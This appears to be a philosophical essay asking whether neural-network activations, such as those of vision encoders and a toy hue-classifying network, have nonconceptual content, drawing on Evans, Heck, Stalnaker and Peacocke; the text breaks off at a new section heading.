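# State and Content Nonconceptualism about Neural Network Activations

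## Concepts, content and network activations

Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if the person, animal or system in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify it. The idea comes from the philosophy of perception. Someone looking at a paint chart might see dozens of reds and be able to name only about five, but many philosophers hold that her visual experience represents each exact shade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), Gareth Evans explicitly introduced the notion in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Later writers extended it to early visual processing, animals and human infants.

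Artificial neural networks are a newer case. When a network processes an image, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These can differ between two shades of red even when the network has no word for either shade and no evident way of thinking about them. If the activations represent the shades, they seem to be candidates for nonconceptual content. But philosophers developed most of the relevant arguments with people in mind, and the few who applied them to networks did so mainly in the early 1990s, when networks were very different from today's. Applying the arguments to networks requires some care with the words "content", "vehicle" and "concept".

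### Content and vehicle

A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way. On the minimal reading Crane gives in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, a state with content has a correctness condition, which is a condition under which it represents the world correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* likens content in this sense to what a newspaper's stories convey, rather than to the things inside a bucket. Suppose someone looks into a mirror without realising it and seems to see a red fish in front of her, when the fish is behind her. Her experience is incorrect. We state its content by saying what would have made it correct, namely a red fish in front of her.

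Many things have content under this thin definition. One of Crane's examples is a tree with 70 rings, which carries the information that it is 70 years old. Some philosophers refuse to count this as content, usually because they think a representation must be able to be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Most naturalistic theories therefore add a function. On these theories, the state represents flies because selection favoured it for detecting flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. For an artificial network, training can serve as the selection history. An activation that merely rises and falls with the redness of an image does not yet meet this standard.

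The vehicle of a representation is whatever carries its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates the distinction with a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory they depict is the content. It also points out that people who study the inner workings of networks use the word "feature" for both. It can mean a unit or direction inside the network, or a property in the world, such as fur or a dog's snout. The vehicle can be hard to identify, since it might be one unit's activation, a direction in the space of possible activations, or a region of that space. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) asks researchers to be explicit about what type of thing they think carries content.

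A vector of activations is a vehicle, and its being a vector leaves open what kind of content it has. Vehicles need not share properties with their contents, as the word "long" shows by being short. So continuous variation in the numbers doesn't show that what they represent varies continuously, or that it is unlike the content of a belief. A language model's activation vector can carry the yes-or-no information that the subject of a sentence is plural. A short code of discrete symbols in a design program can specify a colour more exactly than anyone can see it. On Crane's account, the conceptual structure of beliefs likewise depends on how they relate to one another in inference, and the machinery underneath could be a neural network or even a giant look-up table. A vector might therefore carry conceptual content, content of some other kind, or none, depending on further facts about the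 system.

### The conceptual constraint

A woman believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could accurately describe what makes her belief true as an arrangement of particles, but this would get the content of her belief wrong, because she does not think of her car that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to introduce what it calls the conceptual constraint, which says that anyone who specifies the content of a belief or an utterance may use only concepts that the believer or speaker possesses.

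The constraint rests on the assumptions that a description of someone's belief should be faithful to how she apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends the world depends on the concepts she has. Defenders of nonconceptual content usually keep the first assumption and reject the second, at least for some states. They say that a perceiver can apprehend a shade, a distance or a shape in ways her concepts don't capture, so a faithful description of what she perceives has to use concepts she lacks.

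Evans exempted perception because he thought perceptual systems supply information to a further system that applies concepts, thinks and reasons. Since the information is present before any concept is applied, its content doesn't depend on which concepts the perceiver has. He also doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. On one reading of Evans, perceptual information is not conscious until it reaches the reasoning system, whereas most of the later debate concerns conscious experience. On that reading, his version is easier to apply to a network because it requires no assumption about machine consciousness.

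Evans's account still fits networks only loosely, because his perceiver is a thinker who applies concepts to what her senses deliver, and a network that only classifies images may not be part of any such thinker. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a creature with no concepts could have states with nonconceptual content. Christopher Peacocke at first said it could not, José Luis Bermúdez said it could, and Peacocke later agreed. Network activations may be more like the states that theories of vision assign to the early visual system. David Marr's theory describes some of these states as registering zero-crossings, points where a measure of change in brightness switches sign, which often mark an edge. People can see edges without having the concept of a zero-crossing.

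All this depends on what it takes to possess a concept, and philosophers set different standards for that. The best known is the generality constraint, also from Evans. It requires that someone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and can think that other things are F. A person who can think that the door is green and that the box is heavy must therefore be able to think that the door is heavy and that the box is green. If she could think about greenness only when thinking about that door, she would lack the concept *green*. Clapp and Duhau show in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that the constraint leaves much open, including how many of these recombinations a thinker has to manage and what it takes to entertain one. Evans conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought meets only approximately.

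### Three models of content

Content has to do with correctness, but this leaves open what sort of thing a content is. In the lecture notes *content of perception*, Speaks sets out three answers from the philosophy of language, and the case of Superman shows how they differ. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, but Lois Lane does not know this. She believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot.

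On the possible-worlds model, the content of "Superman can fly" is the set of possible worlds, or ways the world could be, in which the sentence is true. Since Superman is Clark Kent, "Clark Kent can fly" is true in exactly the same worlds and has the same content. So does "Superman can fly and 13 × 17 = 221", because the arithmetic is true in every possible world and so excludes none from the set.

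On the Russellian model, named after Bertrand Russell, contents are made up of the things they are about. The content of "Superman can fly" is a complex made up of Superman himself and the property of being able to fly. The sentence with the arithmetic now has a different content, because its content includes numbers. "Clark Kent can fly" still has the same content as "Superman can fly", because it is about the same man and property.

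On Gottlob Frege's model, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" differ in content, even though Superman is Clark Kent. A Fregean content contains ways of thinking about objects and properties, which Frege called senses, rather than the objects and properties themselves. Two sentences differ in content if a rational person who understands both could accept one and reject the other, as Lois Lane does with these two.

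| Model | Content of "Superman can fly" | Same as "Clark Kent can fly"? | Same as "Superman can fly and 13 × 17 = 221"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible-worlds | The set of worlds in which that man can fly | Yes | Yes |
| Russellian | That man, with the property of being able to fly | Yes | No |
| Fregean | A way of thinking of the man, with a way of thinking of flying | No | No |

Fregean senses count as concepts here because they are constituents of thought that a thinker can possess and reuse. If beliefs have Fregean contents, the conceptual constraint follows almost immediately, since it is hard to see how anyone could believe a complex of concepts while lacking one of them. The possible-worlds model uses sets of possible worlds to specify everything people believe, though few believers have any grasp of such sets. On this model all content is nonconceptual, including the content of beliefs,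 as Robert Stalnaker has argued. Russellian contents contain no concepts either, although a Russellian can still hold that believing one requires concepts.

The choice of a model of content therefore changes what a claim about networks means. Suppose an activation vector represents a patch of an image as red. If its content is a set of possible worlds, calling that content nonconceptual does not distinguish it from the content of any belief. If beliefs have Fregean contents, the same claim is much stronger, because it implies that the vector's content is made of something other than senses. Speaks, writing about human perception, thinks senses are a poor fit for perceptual content. Two experiences that ascribed the same properties to the same objects under different senses would either feel different without anything appearing different, which he finds implausible, or feel the same, which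 would make the extra distinction unnecessary.

### Encoders, embeddings and probes

A digital photograph enters a network as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A vision transformer, one common design, might take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies each list by a matrix of weights learned in training to get a vector for the patch, then adds another vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid.

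The patch vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other patches, so a vector that at first summarised a few local colours comes to depend on the whole picture. The vectors that leave the last layer are the patches' embeddings. To get a single embedding for the image, a designer can average these or use an extra vector that passes through the layers with the patch vectors. Such a network is called a vision encoder. Many encoders learn from pictures paired with captions. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. This favours embeddings that keep the kind of detail captions mention, though other details may survive too.

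A language model also works on vectors. As Millière and Buckner explain, it breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a generic embedding, which the layers then refine according to context. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To join a vision encoder to a language model, engineers often train a small connecting network that converts each patch embedding into a vector of the length the language model uses for tokens. The converted vectors go into the sequence next to those for the user's question, and the language model processes them all together. Such a system need not translate the picture into words before it begins to answer. A vision-language model may therefore fail to report a detail because the encoder never captured it, because the connecting network lost it, or because the language model received it but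 didn't use it.

Researchers tell these cases apart with probes. The simplest common type is a linear classifier, which takes an activation vector *h*, computes a score *w·h + b*, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the number *b* to labeled examples, then test the classifier on new ones. Another type of probe measures the similarity of two embeddings, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. If a linear probe can tell red patches from orange ones in new images, the vectors carry information that separates red from orange.

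A probe can detect information in a network's activations that the network does not use. Millière and Buckner discuss a probe that detects from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the information about number and leaving the rest intact. Experiments of this kind did impair the models' ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that the models relied on the information. But a state might cause the right verb forms without representing anything, and calling it correct or incorrect requires a theory of what it has the function of representing. Given such a theory, a probe can help identify errors. Suppose a model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject,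 the probe reads "plural" from its activations, and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb. The mistake then looks like misrepresentation.

A probe also does not reveal which concepts a system has, because the researcher supplies the labels. A probe might sort vectors into "shade 27" and "shade 29" with perfect accuracy even if only the person who labelled the training examples has concepts of those two shades. Nor does the result show what kind of content the vectors have, because a classifier with two outputs will return one of two answers whether it reads from something like a sentence or something like a picture.

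### Cussins, Chrisley and the connectionist beginnings

Writers first connected nonconceptual content with neural networks during the revival of connectionism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to the 1980s. Connectionism studies cognition through networks of simple interconnected units, while its rival, the classical approach, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argued that classical cognitive science had taken its theory of representation from logic and so could explain the mind only through relations among concepts, and between concepts and the body's sensors and effectors. He called this style of explanation conceptualist and thought it wrong for connectionism.

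Cussins needed another way to say what a network's states represent. On his definition, which Crane quotes and builds on, a property is nonconceptual if the theory's privileged description of it uses concepts that an organism need not have in order to instantiate the property. Cussins proposed to describe the content of experience through abilities. *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (Cussins 1992), which develops a somewhat different theory from his 1990 one, gives the example of a person who sees a coffee mug. A theorist can capture what the mug means to her by citing her abilities to grasp it, to follow it as it moves and to notice changes in it. She is thinking about the mug and needs no concepts of these abilities, which are available to her as know-how. Cussins held that a connectionist network was the natural mechanism to underlie this kind of content.

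Ron Chrisley turned the proposal into a working program, the Connectionist Navigational Map, and reported on it in a 1993 paper. *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* (Chrisley and Holland 1994) describes a roughly similar set-up. A simulated agent moves about a nine-by-nine grid and receives a four-bit sensation in each cell. Only 16 sensations are possible for the 81 cells, so many cells produce the same one. The network has two parts. One takes a five-number code for the agent's present location and a code for its next move, and produces a code for the new location. The other takes a location code and predicts the sensation there. The agent makes a round trip from a home cell and stores its moves and sensations, and the network then trains on the stored route until its predictions are right. Nobody gives the network a map or tells it where the agent is, so whatever the location codes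 represent, they come to represent it through training.

Early in training, the network typically produced a different code each time the route returned to the same cell. Chrisley and Holland call such representation pre-objective because it concerns the world but does not present a place as existing independently of the agent and its path. With further training, the codes for a cell that the route crossed twice often came to function alike. What the network had learned with one code then carried over to the other, and the network could predict what the agent would meet on a path it had never taken. The 1993 paper treated this as a step from perspective-bound representation towards something more objective, and so more like a concept.

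The 1994 paper withdraws part of that claim. Holland had found that codes also converged for different cells that merely produced the same sensation, so the network may often have been grouping sensations when it seemed to be identifying places. In one trained network, two location codes 0.74 apart led to the same predicted sensation for four of the eight possible next moves, while a pair 0.87 apart agreed on five. This is a single case from a tiny network, but it matters for anyone who infers content from the distance between two embeddings, since vectors that are close together can still have different effects.

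Chrisley's network had about a hundred adjustable connections, whereas a vision encoder today commonly has hundreds of millions, but other differences probably matter more. Chrisley's network learned from the consequences of moves, which suited Cussins's idea that abilities to act fix content. An encoder trained on captioned photographs has never moved or handled objects, so it is unclear which abilities could fix the content of its embeddings. A present-day encoder may also feed a language model that answers questions in sentences, and there is a far stronger case that this whole system has concepts than that a program predicting four binary digits did. The case for nonconceptual content in present-day networks therefore has to be made afresh, and it has to separate two claims that Heck distinguished in 2000. State nonconceptualism about activations holds that a network can be in a state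 with content without possessing the concepts needed to specify that content. Content nonconceptualism holds that the content of such a state is of a different kind from the content of a belief.

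## The state view: representing without having the concepts

Heck's distinction grew out of an ambiguity in Evans, who held that a person's concepts limit her beliefs but not her perceptions. This is a claim about what it takes to be in a perceptual state, and it does not immediately imply that the state has a particular kind of content. In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) separated the two issues while defending a form of Evans's view against John McDowell, who holds that perception can give reasons for belief only if its content is conceptual. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck later redrew the line between the two claims, which he calls the state view and the content view, and described the content view as the stronger.

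### Concept-dependent and concept-independent states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the state view in terms of types of state. A type of contentful state is concept-dependent if, to be in such a state, a subject must have the concepts needed to specify its content. Belief is the standard example. A type of state is concept-independent if a subject can be in such a state while lacking some or all of the concepts needed to specify its content. The state view holds that perception is concept-independent.

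The state view is a claim about what is possible. A painter who has a concept for every red on a paint chart is no counterexample, provided that someone without those concepts could have the same type of experience. For the same reason, conceptualists need to show that people could not have their perceptions without the concepts those perceptions call for, not just that people have all those concepts.

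Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, says that a state has absolutely nonconceptual content if its content is of a different kind from the content of beliefs and thoughts. It has relatively nonconceptual content, for a given person at a given time, if its content includes something she does not then grasp. The absolute version is the content view. The relative version is close to the state view, but it concerns what a person actually lacks, so it can stop being true of her when she learns something. Raftopoulos and Müller, in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, take from Michael Tye the related point that, on the usual definitions, content that is nonconceptual for one person may be conceptual for another who has the concepts.

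Speaks gives an example of an argument that confuses the two senses. Peacocke argued in 2001 that animals have no concepts, that people and animals can both represent a flat brown surface as being at a certain distance, and that some human perceptual content is therefore nonconceptual. If "nonconceptual" means "of a different kind from the content of belief", the animals' lack of concepts doesn't show that their content is nonconceptual. If it means "not grasped by the perceiver", the conclusion about people doesn't follow, because people might grasp what animals do not. It is easy to make the same mistake about a vision encoder. Even if the encoder has no concepts and represents a distance that people also represent, this doesn't show what kind of content either has.

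### A network with one hidden unit

Heck and Speaks wrote about perceivers, mostly human ones, and do not defend extending their definitions to neural networks. The easiest network to start with is one small enough to describe completely.

Suppose a network receives a camera's reading of a uniform patch of colour. Its one hidden unit, a unit between input and output, tracks the patch's hue. Hue is a colour's position on a circle, measured in degrees, that runs from pure red at 0 through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 360. If the hue is *h*, the unit's activation is *a = h*/360. The network then outputs one of six words, "red" for hues from 0 to 60 degrees, then "yellow", "green", "cyan", "blue" and "magenta" for each successive 60-degree range. One way to build this is to number the words from 0 to 5 in that order, give word *k* the score *ka − k*(*k* + 1)/12, and have the network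 output the highest-scoring word.

A patch with a hue of 10 degrees produces an activation of about 0.028, and one with a hue of 25 degrees produces about 0.069. Most people would see the first as nearly pure red and the second as distinctly orange. The network outputs "red" for both, because "red" scores 0 each time and "yellow", the next-highest label, scores less than 0.

On theories that tie content to function, whether the activation represents the exact hue or merely varies with it depends on the network's training. Suppose engineers trained the hidden unit together with a second output that had to reproduce the patch's exact hue, then removed that output. The unit's function is then plausibly to track exact hue. If a camera fault makes a 10-degree patch produce an activation of 0.069, the unit misrepresents the patch, even though the answer "red" is still correct. If training had rewarded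 only correct words, the case for exact content would be weaker, since any activation in the red range would have served equally well.

If the unit represents exact hue, the state claim seems to be true of this network. Specifying what an activation of 0.028 represents requires the concept of a 10-degree hue, which the network lacks. If using a word reliably counts as having a concept, the network has six concepts, but none is specific enough to pick out that hue. Under the generality constraint, it has no concepts, because it cannot combine *red* with anything else to form a thought.

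If we adopt a much more permissive standard, on which having a concept takes only the ability to discriminate, the network may have a concept of the 10-degree hue after all, because its hidden unit responds differently to 10 and 25 degrees. But then nearly anything that represents a property would have a concept of it, and the state claim would fail almost by definition. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, rules out such standards because they would give concepts to the babies and animals whose apparent lack of them partly motivates the view.

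As Heck says, the state view is neutral about what the activation's content is. It might be the set of possible worlds in which the patch has a hue of 10 degrees, or a Russellian complex of the patch and that hue, and a person could believe either of these. It might also be something that no belief could have as its content.

Giving the network more concepts would not settle the matter either. Suppose engineers replaced the six words with 360 and connected them to enough reasoning for the network to count as having a concept of each hue. The unit's content would no longer be nonconceptual in Speaks's relative sense, but the state would still be concept-independent on Heck's definition, because the earlier network was in the same state without the concepts.

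### Four combinations

Crowther (2006), in *Two Conceptions of Conceptualism and Nonconceptualism*, argues that the two claims are independent, since one concerns what composes a content and the other concerns whether a subject needs certain concepts to be in a state with that content. Mixed positions are therefore coherent, and Crowther thinks some have motivations of their own. Conceptualism divides in the same way. *A New Framework for Conceptualism* defines content conceptualism as the view that perceptual experiences, like beliefs, have Fregean propositions as their contents, and state conceptualism as the view that the perceiver has a concept for each item her experience represents.

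The table applies the distinction to networks. It sorts states rather than whole systems, so one network could have states in several cells.

| | Content claim true | Content claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **State claim true** | The hue unit needs no concept of a 10-degree hue, and it represents the hue in a way that no belief does. | The hue unit needs no concept of a 10-degree hue, but it represents just what a person believes when she believes that the patch has that hue. |
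| **State claim false** | Given the word "giraffe", a network marks the part of a photograph that a giraffe fills. The map is like a picture, but only a system with the concept *giraffe* can be in this state. Doubtful, because a network that merely traces outlines might produce the same map. | A vision-language model is in the state that leads it to answer "That is a giraffe". The state has the content of a belief and requires the concept *giraffe*. Plausible for this state, but doubtful for the hue unit, which would need a concept of every hue. |

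The lower left cell is the hardest to fill. A network may use a concept to produce a state without the state requiring that concept, and the giraffe map seems to be an example. Filling the cell would require showing that nothing could be in the same state without having the concept, even though the concept is not part of the state's content.

The views in the two upper cells differ only in the kind of content they assign to the hue unit. Both are compatible with everything described so far about the unit's activations and the network's answers.

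### The case for stopping at the state claim

The most direct reason to accept the state view without the content view is Stalnaker's view that all content consists of sets of possible worlds. Stalnaker (1990) defends this coarse-grained conception as adequate for explaining how thought and language relate. If there is only one kind of content, the content view is false of every state. Perception and belief could still differ in whether they require a subject to have the relevant concepts, and the state view describes that difference.

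The theory fits the hue network well. The content of the activation 0.028 is the set of worlds in which the patch has a hue of about 10 degrees. The content of the answer "red" is the set of worlds in which the patch's hue is between 0 and 60 degrees. The first set is a subset of the second, so going from the activation to the word loses information but doesn't change the kind of content.

Heck's later paper raises a familiar problem for the view that contents are sets of worlds. Two beliefs can be true in exactly the same worlds and still lead people to act differently. Sets of worlds also do not naturally explain why someone who believes that *a* is F, and that all Fs are G, tends to conclude that *a* is G. Heck takes such patterns as a reason to think that the contents of beliefs have internal structure. The hue unit draws no inferences, so the objection does not apply to Stalnaker's account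 of its activation. But if the objection succeeds for beliefs and the activation's content has no such structure, there are two kinds of content.

Another argument for stopping at the state view is that people seem to be able to believe exactly what they see. In Heck's example, someone sees that her cup is yellow and so believes that it is. On Heck's importation model, the content of her perception becomes the content of her belief. The state view is compatible with this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Byrne and Speaks have counted that in its favour. A defender of the content view has to explain how a perception can be a reason for a belief when the two have different kinds of content. Heck agrees that this needs explaining and thinks it can be explained.

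Byrne and Speaks are awkward sources of support for the state view, though. In *Perception and conceptual content*, Byrne (2013) says that the important dispute is about content, and takes the conceptualist side. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) goes further and argues that all perception involves concepts. On this account, having the concept *dog* means having some belief about dogs as such. Simpler animals never doubt their senses, so they had no need to evolve a separate step of accepting what they perceive before believing it. Humans probably inherited the same arrangement and later acquired the ability to inhibit the resulting beliefs. Byrne suggests that when two lines look unequal but we know they are equal, we believe both that they are equal and that they are unequal. Even bees, which can learn mazes and tell two objects from three, would have beliefs and therefore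 concepts.

If Byrne is right, the state view is false of perception. But he describes the evolutionary argument as less than decisive, and the claim that we hold contradictory beliefs about the lines is hard to accept. It also isn't clear that his argument applies to the hue network. Byrne sees no need to attribute perception to a paramecium, since it merely registers stimulation, and a network with one hidden unit seems more like the paramecium than the bee. Such a network could still satisfy the state claim if its activation has content without being a perception.

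Speaks raises a different worry, that arguments for relatively nonconceptual content tend to require too much for possessing a concept. He finds a weak standard plausible, on which someone possesses a concept if she can have thoughts that involve it. A person looking at a colour can presumably think about that colour, and would therefore meet this standard. This is a serious difficulty for the state view of human experience, but a much smaller one for the hue network, which has no thoughts that could involve a 10-degree hue.

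Sanhueza Rodríguez has recently defended the state view without relying on Stalnaker's theory or the importation model. He points out that some philosophers deny that perceptual experience fundamentally has content, because they take it to be a direct relation of awareness to objects. They cannot accept the content view, but they can agree that having an experience does not require concepts. To accommodate them, he offers a version of the state view that leaves content out, on which an experience is nonconceptual if a subject need not possess any particular concept to have it.

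This also lets Sanhueza Rodríguez answer three objections from José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio. The first is that the state view has to model perception on belief, and that sets of worlds or Russellian complexes cannot capture how things look. He replies that the state view does not require perception and belief to share a kind of content. Bermúdez also argues that what a person can discriminate depends on the content of her perception, so the state view needs an account of that content. Sanhueza Rodríguez suggests that the content may instead depend on what she can discriminate, or that how things look to her may simply consist in that ability. The third objection is that the state view gives no reason why belief should require concepts when perception does not. He answers that perceptions are ways in which the environment affects an organism, so the world does for perceptions what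 concepts do for beliefs.

The last reply applies well to the hue unit, whose activation depends only on the camera's reading and the network's fixed weights. Those who keep the two claims apart and those who think the first entails the second disagree about whether this reply explains the difference or leads back to a difference in content. The version of the state claim that leaves out content is less useful for networks. It is a substantial claim that a human experience requires no particular concept, but a processor's temperature requires none either, and neither does an activation that represents nothing. For networks, the state claim is interesting only if it concerns states that have content.

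### Whose concepts count?

Concept-dependence is defined for a subject that thinks and perceives, and a vision encoder on its own may not be one. If the encoder has no concepts at all but its activations have content, it trivially satisfies the state claim. Similarly, a person's retina has no concept of scarlet, but that isn't evidence that her experience is nonconceptual.

A more interesting case is a system that has concepts but does not need them for some of its states. Suppose engineers connect the hue unit to a large language model. From its training on text, the language model can say that a hue of 10 degrees is close to pure red and that the opposite hue is at 190 degrees. If concept possession consists in making the right inferences, it arguably has the concept of a 10-degree hue. But suppose that when it is connected to the camera, the combined system answers "red" to both patches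 and cannot say which of them has the 10-degree hue. The system seems to have the concept, but it cannot apply it to what its own hidden unit represents. (Whether real vision-language models have gaps like this is a matter for experiments on naming.)

For this combined system, we can ask whether the encoder, the language model or the whole system possesses the concept. The encoder trivially does not. The language model and the whole system do, at least by the inferential standard, so the hue unit's content is not relatively nonconceptual for the whole system. The state is still concept-independent on Heck's definition. A fourth option is to ask about the use of concepts instead of their possession. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* argues that we can infer what kind of state someone is in from whether she has to exercise the relevant concepts to be in it. In many vision-language models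 the encoder finishes its work before the language model starts, so the system is not exercising the language model's concepts when the encoder produces its activations.

The whole system is probably the best choice of subject, with the encoder's activations as states inside it. This makes the state claim non-trivial, since the system may well have concepts. It also matches a distinction philosophers already make about people. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson distinguishes attributing content to the person from attributing it at the subpersonal level, and notes that attributing to people states whose contents they cannot articulate raises problems about concept possession. An encoder's activations are more like subpersonal states than like a person's experiences.

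### Isolated and impenetrable states

Subpersonal states were a favourite example of nonconceptual content long before the debate extended to vision encoders. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition credit speakers with tacit knowledge of a grammar, and they state its rules using technical concepts that most speakers have never encountered. Theories of early vision similarly describe visual states using concepts that most perceivers lack. The usual reason for denying speakers these concepts goes beyond the states being unconscious, since believing that the Earth goes round the Sun requires concepts even when the believer is not thinking about it.

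In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich identifies two features that distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states, his term for the other states that help to cause beliefs. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness, and they are inferentially integrated, meaning that a person can combine them with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions. A state that registers a rule of grammar, for example, helps a person understand speech but otherwise doesn't interact with her beliefs.

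A representation can be accessible to a person but inferentially isolated from her beliefs. A later essay, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a certain principle of syntax is true and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken. Yet she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken.

Inferential integration is the more useful feature for networks, because it can be tested without deciding whether a network is conscious. Suppose someone shows the combined system a sample with a hue of 10 degrees and says that paint of exactly this colour came from the first factory and all other red paint from the second. They then show it a patch of 25 degrees. If the system can work out which factory the patch came from, information about exact hue is available to its reasoning. If it cannot, even though the hidden unit's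 activation differs between the two colours, that information is isolated in roughly Stich's sense. A fair test would also check that the system can solve the same puzzle with red and blue paint. Failure on the hue puzzle would support the state claim for the whole system, because the system would be representing a hue that it cannot reason about. Success would not refute the claim, because it might still be possible for a system to be in that state without having the concept.

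Raftopoulos and Müller make a stronger proposal about human vision. They hold that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from cognitively impenetrable mechanisms, which take information from a scene without any influence from what the perceiver knows or believes. Their evidence comes from the timing and wiring of the visual system. A signal reaches the first visual area of the cortex in about 40 milliseconds and travels forward from there. The visual areas then exchange signals among themselves, and areas involved in memory and other higher functions join in only later. On their account, the content of the states formed before that last stage is nonconceptual. They also think this content differs in kind from conceptual content, which goes beyond the state view.

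This standard implies that many vision encoders have only nonconceptual content, which is a reason to doubt it. When an encoder runs before the language model and receives no signals back from it, changing the user's question doesn't change the embeddings. But if the encoder was trained on captions, its embeddings may neatly separate photographs of giraffes, zebras and horses. These embeddings could still involve concepts, even though the language model's concepts had no influence while the encoder was running. Concepts also influenced the encoder during training, through the people who wrote the captions.

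The other half of the proposal, that only impenetrable mechanisms yield nonconceptual content, also faces objections. Tye discusses the figure that looks either like a vase or like two faces. A viewer's concept of a vase may help her see the vase, but someone without the concept could presumably have the same experience. Fiona Macpherson makes a similar point about a 2006 experiment in which Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, because a banana that was actually grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas had altered the colour they saw, but people who know nothing of bananas can also experience that colour.

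In both cases, concepts help cause a state that does not require them. The giraffe map in the table is a doubtful example for the same reason. Toribio has argued that impenetrability is neither necessary nor sufficient even for early vision, the case Raftopoulos and Müller had in mind. Raftopoulos has since defended the proposal. For networks, we cannot tell from the wiring diagram alone whether a state depends on concepts.

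### Is the content only "as if"?

All of this assumes that subpersonal states really represent something. McDowell denies this and holds that their content is merely "as if" content. John Searle has argued for the same conclusion. On this view, researchers may find it useful to describe the early visual system as if it represented edges, but only the person sees anything. If they are right, the activation 0.028 in the hue network does not literally represent a hue, so the state claim about it is false.

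Defenders of subpersonal content reply that cognitive scientists attribute content to such states, and that philosophers including Tyler Burge, Frances Egan and Bermúdez have given accounts of subpersonal representation that support the practice. The practice is weak evidence by itself, since McDowell can agree that attributing content is useful. A better test is whether the content explains anything. In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, Toribio discusses the worry that, in human perception, the content philosophers find in subpersonal states may not be the content that explains what a person does. She thinks this worry succeeds against some arguments for nonconceptual content but not others.

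In the hue network, exact hue helps explain when a camera error changes the answer. The network gives the same word for patches of 10 and 25 degrees, but a patch of 55 degrees is close to the boundary with "yellow". An error of 6 degrees can change the word there, but not at 10 degrees. As McDowell could point out, a single network's activations and weights explain this pattern without any mention of what they represent. But another network might encode hue as the sine and cosine of its angle, and so share no activations with the first. If it uses the same six words, it will tend to make its mistakes near the same boundaries. The natural explanation for this similarity is that both networks represent hue and sort it into the same six ranges.

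Heck gives much the same reason for attributing content to mental states, which is that we want to explain things in terms of it. An opponent can still insist that genuine content also requires a subject with a point of view. The problem would then extend beyond encoders, because a vision-language model's answers would have genuine content of their own only if the whole system were such a subject.

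## The content view, first form: scenario content in vision networks

A network can represent an exact hue without having a concept of it, but this doesn't settle whether a belief could have the same kind of content. Defenders of the content view must say what nonconceptual content consists of. Christopher Peacocke gave the most developed answer in 1992. On his account, the basic content of a perception is the set of ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the perception correct. He called this scenario content. Eva Schmidt has since argued from a perceiver's lack of concepts to the conclusion that perception has this kind of content, but Peacocke defines it without mentioning which concepts the perceiver lacks.

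### From a kitchen to a scenario

Suppose a woman sees a red kettle a metre in front of her. To specify the scenario content of her experience, a theorist starts with an origin and axes fixed on her body, for instance the centre of her chest and the directions front–back, left–right and up–down. The choice of axes matters because they capture differences in where things seem to be. In one of Peacocke's examples, someone looks at Buckingham Palace, first with his body facing it and then with his body turned to the right. His view is the same both times, but the second time he experiences the palace as off to one side.

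Next, the theorist notes whether there is a surface at each of the points around the woman that she can only just tell apart. For each surface, the theorist adds its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The theorist may record these values in degrees and centimetres, but the woman need not think in either. She sees the kettle as being at that distance, and it would be odd to ask whether she sees it as 100 centimetres or 39 inches away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such content unit-free.

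Her experience leaves much open, such as what is behind her and what is inside the kettle, so many ways of filling the space fit it. In *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (1992, online 2009), Peacocke describes the content as a spatial type whose instances are exactly these ways of filling the space. He calls such a type a scenario.

A scenario by itself is neither correct nor incorrect, because it doesn't concern any particular place. The last step is to put the origin and axes at a real location and add the time of the experience, which gives what Peacocke calls a positioned scenario. It is correct if the space around the woman at that moment is filled in one of the ways the scenario includes. Tappenden (2007) explains in *Perceptual Experiences, Concepts and the Reasons Behind our Beliefs* that including the time lets us assess a perception outright, without appealing to what happened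 earlier or will happen later.

Peacocke held that the positioned scenario is itself the content of the experience. It has no concepts among its parts, although a theorist needs concepts to describe it. Someone who shares Stalnaker's view of content may see nothing new in this, since a set of ways of filling the space around a perceiver is much like a set of possible worlds. The main differences are that a scenario covers only that space and that the perceiver's body provides its axes. Peacocke can say that experiences and beliefs have different kinds of content because he takes beliefs to have Fregean contents, which are made up of concepts. Scenario content therefore supports the content view only in combination with a theory of belief.

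### An occupancy grid

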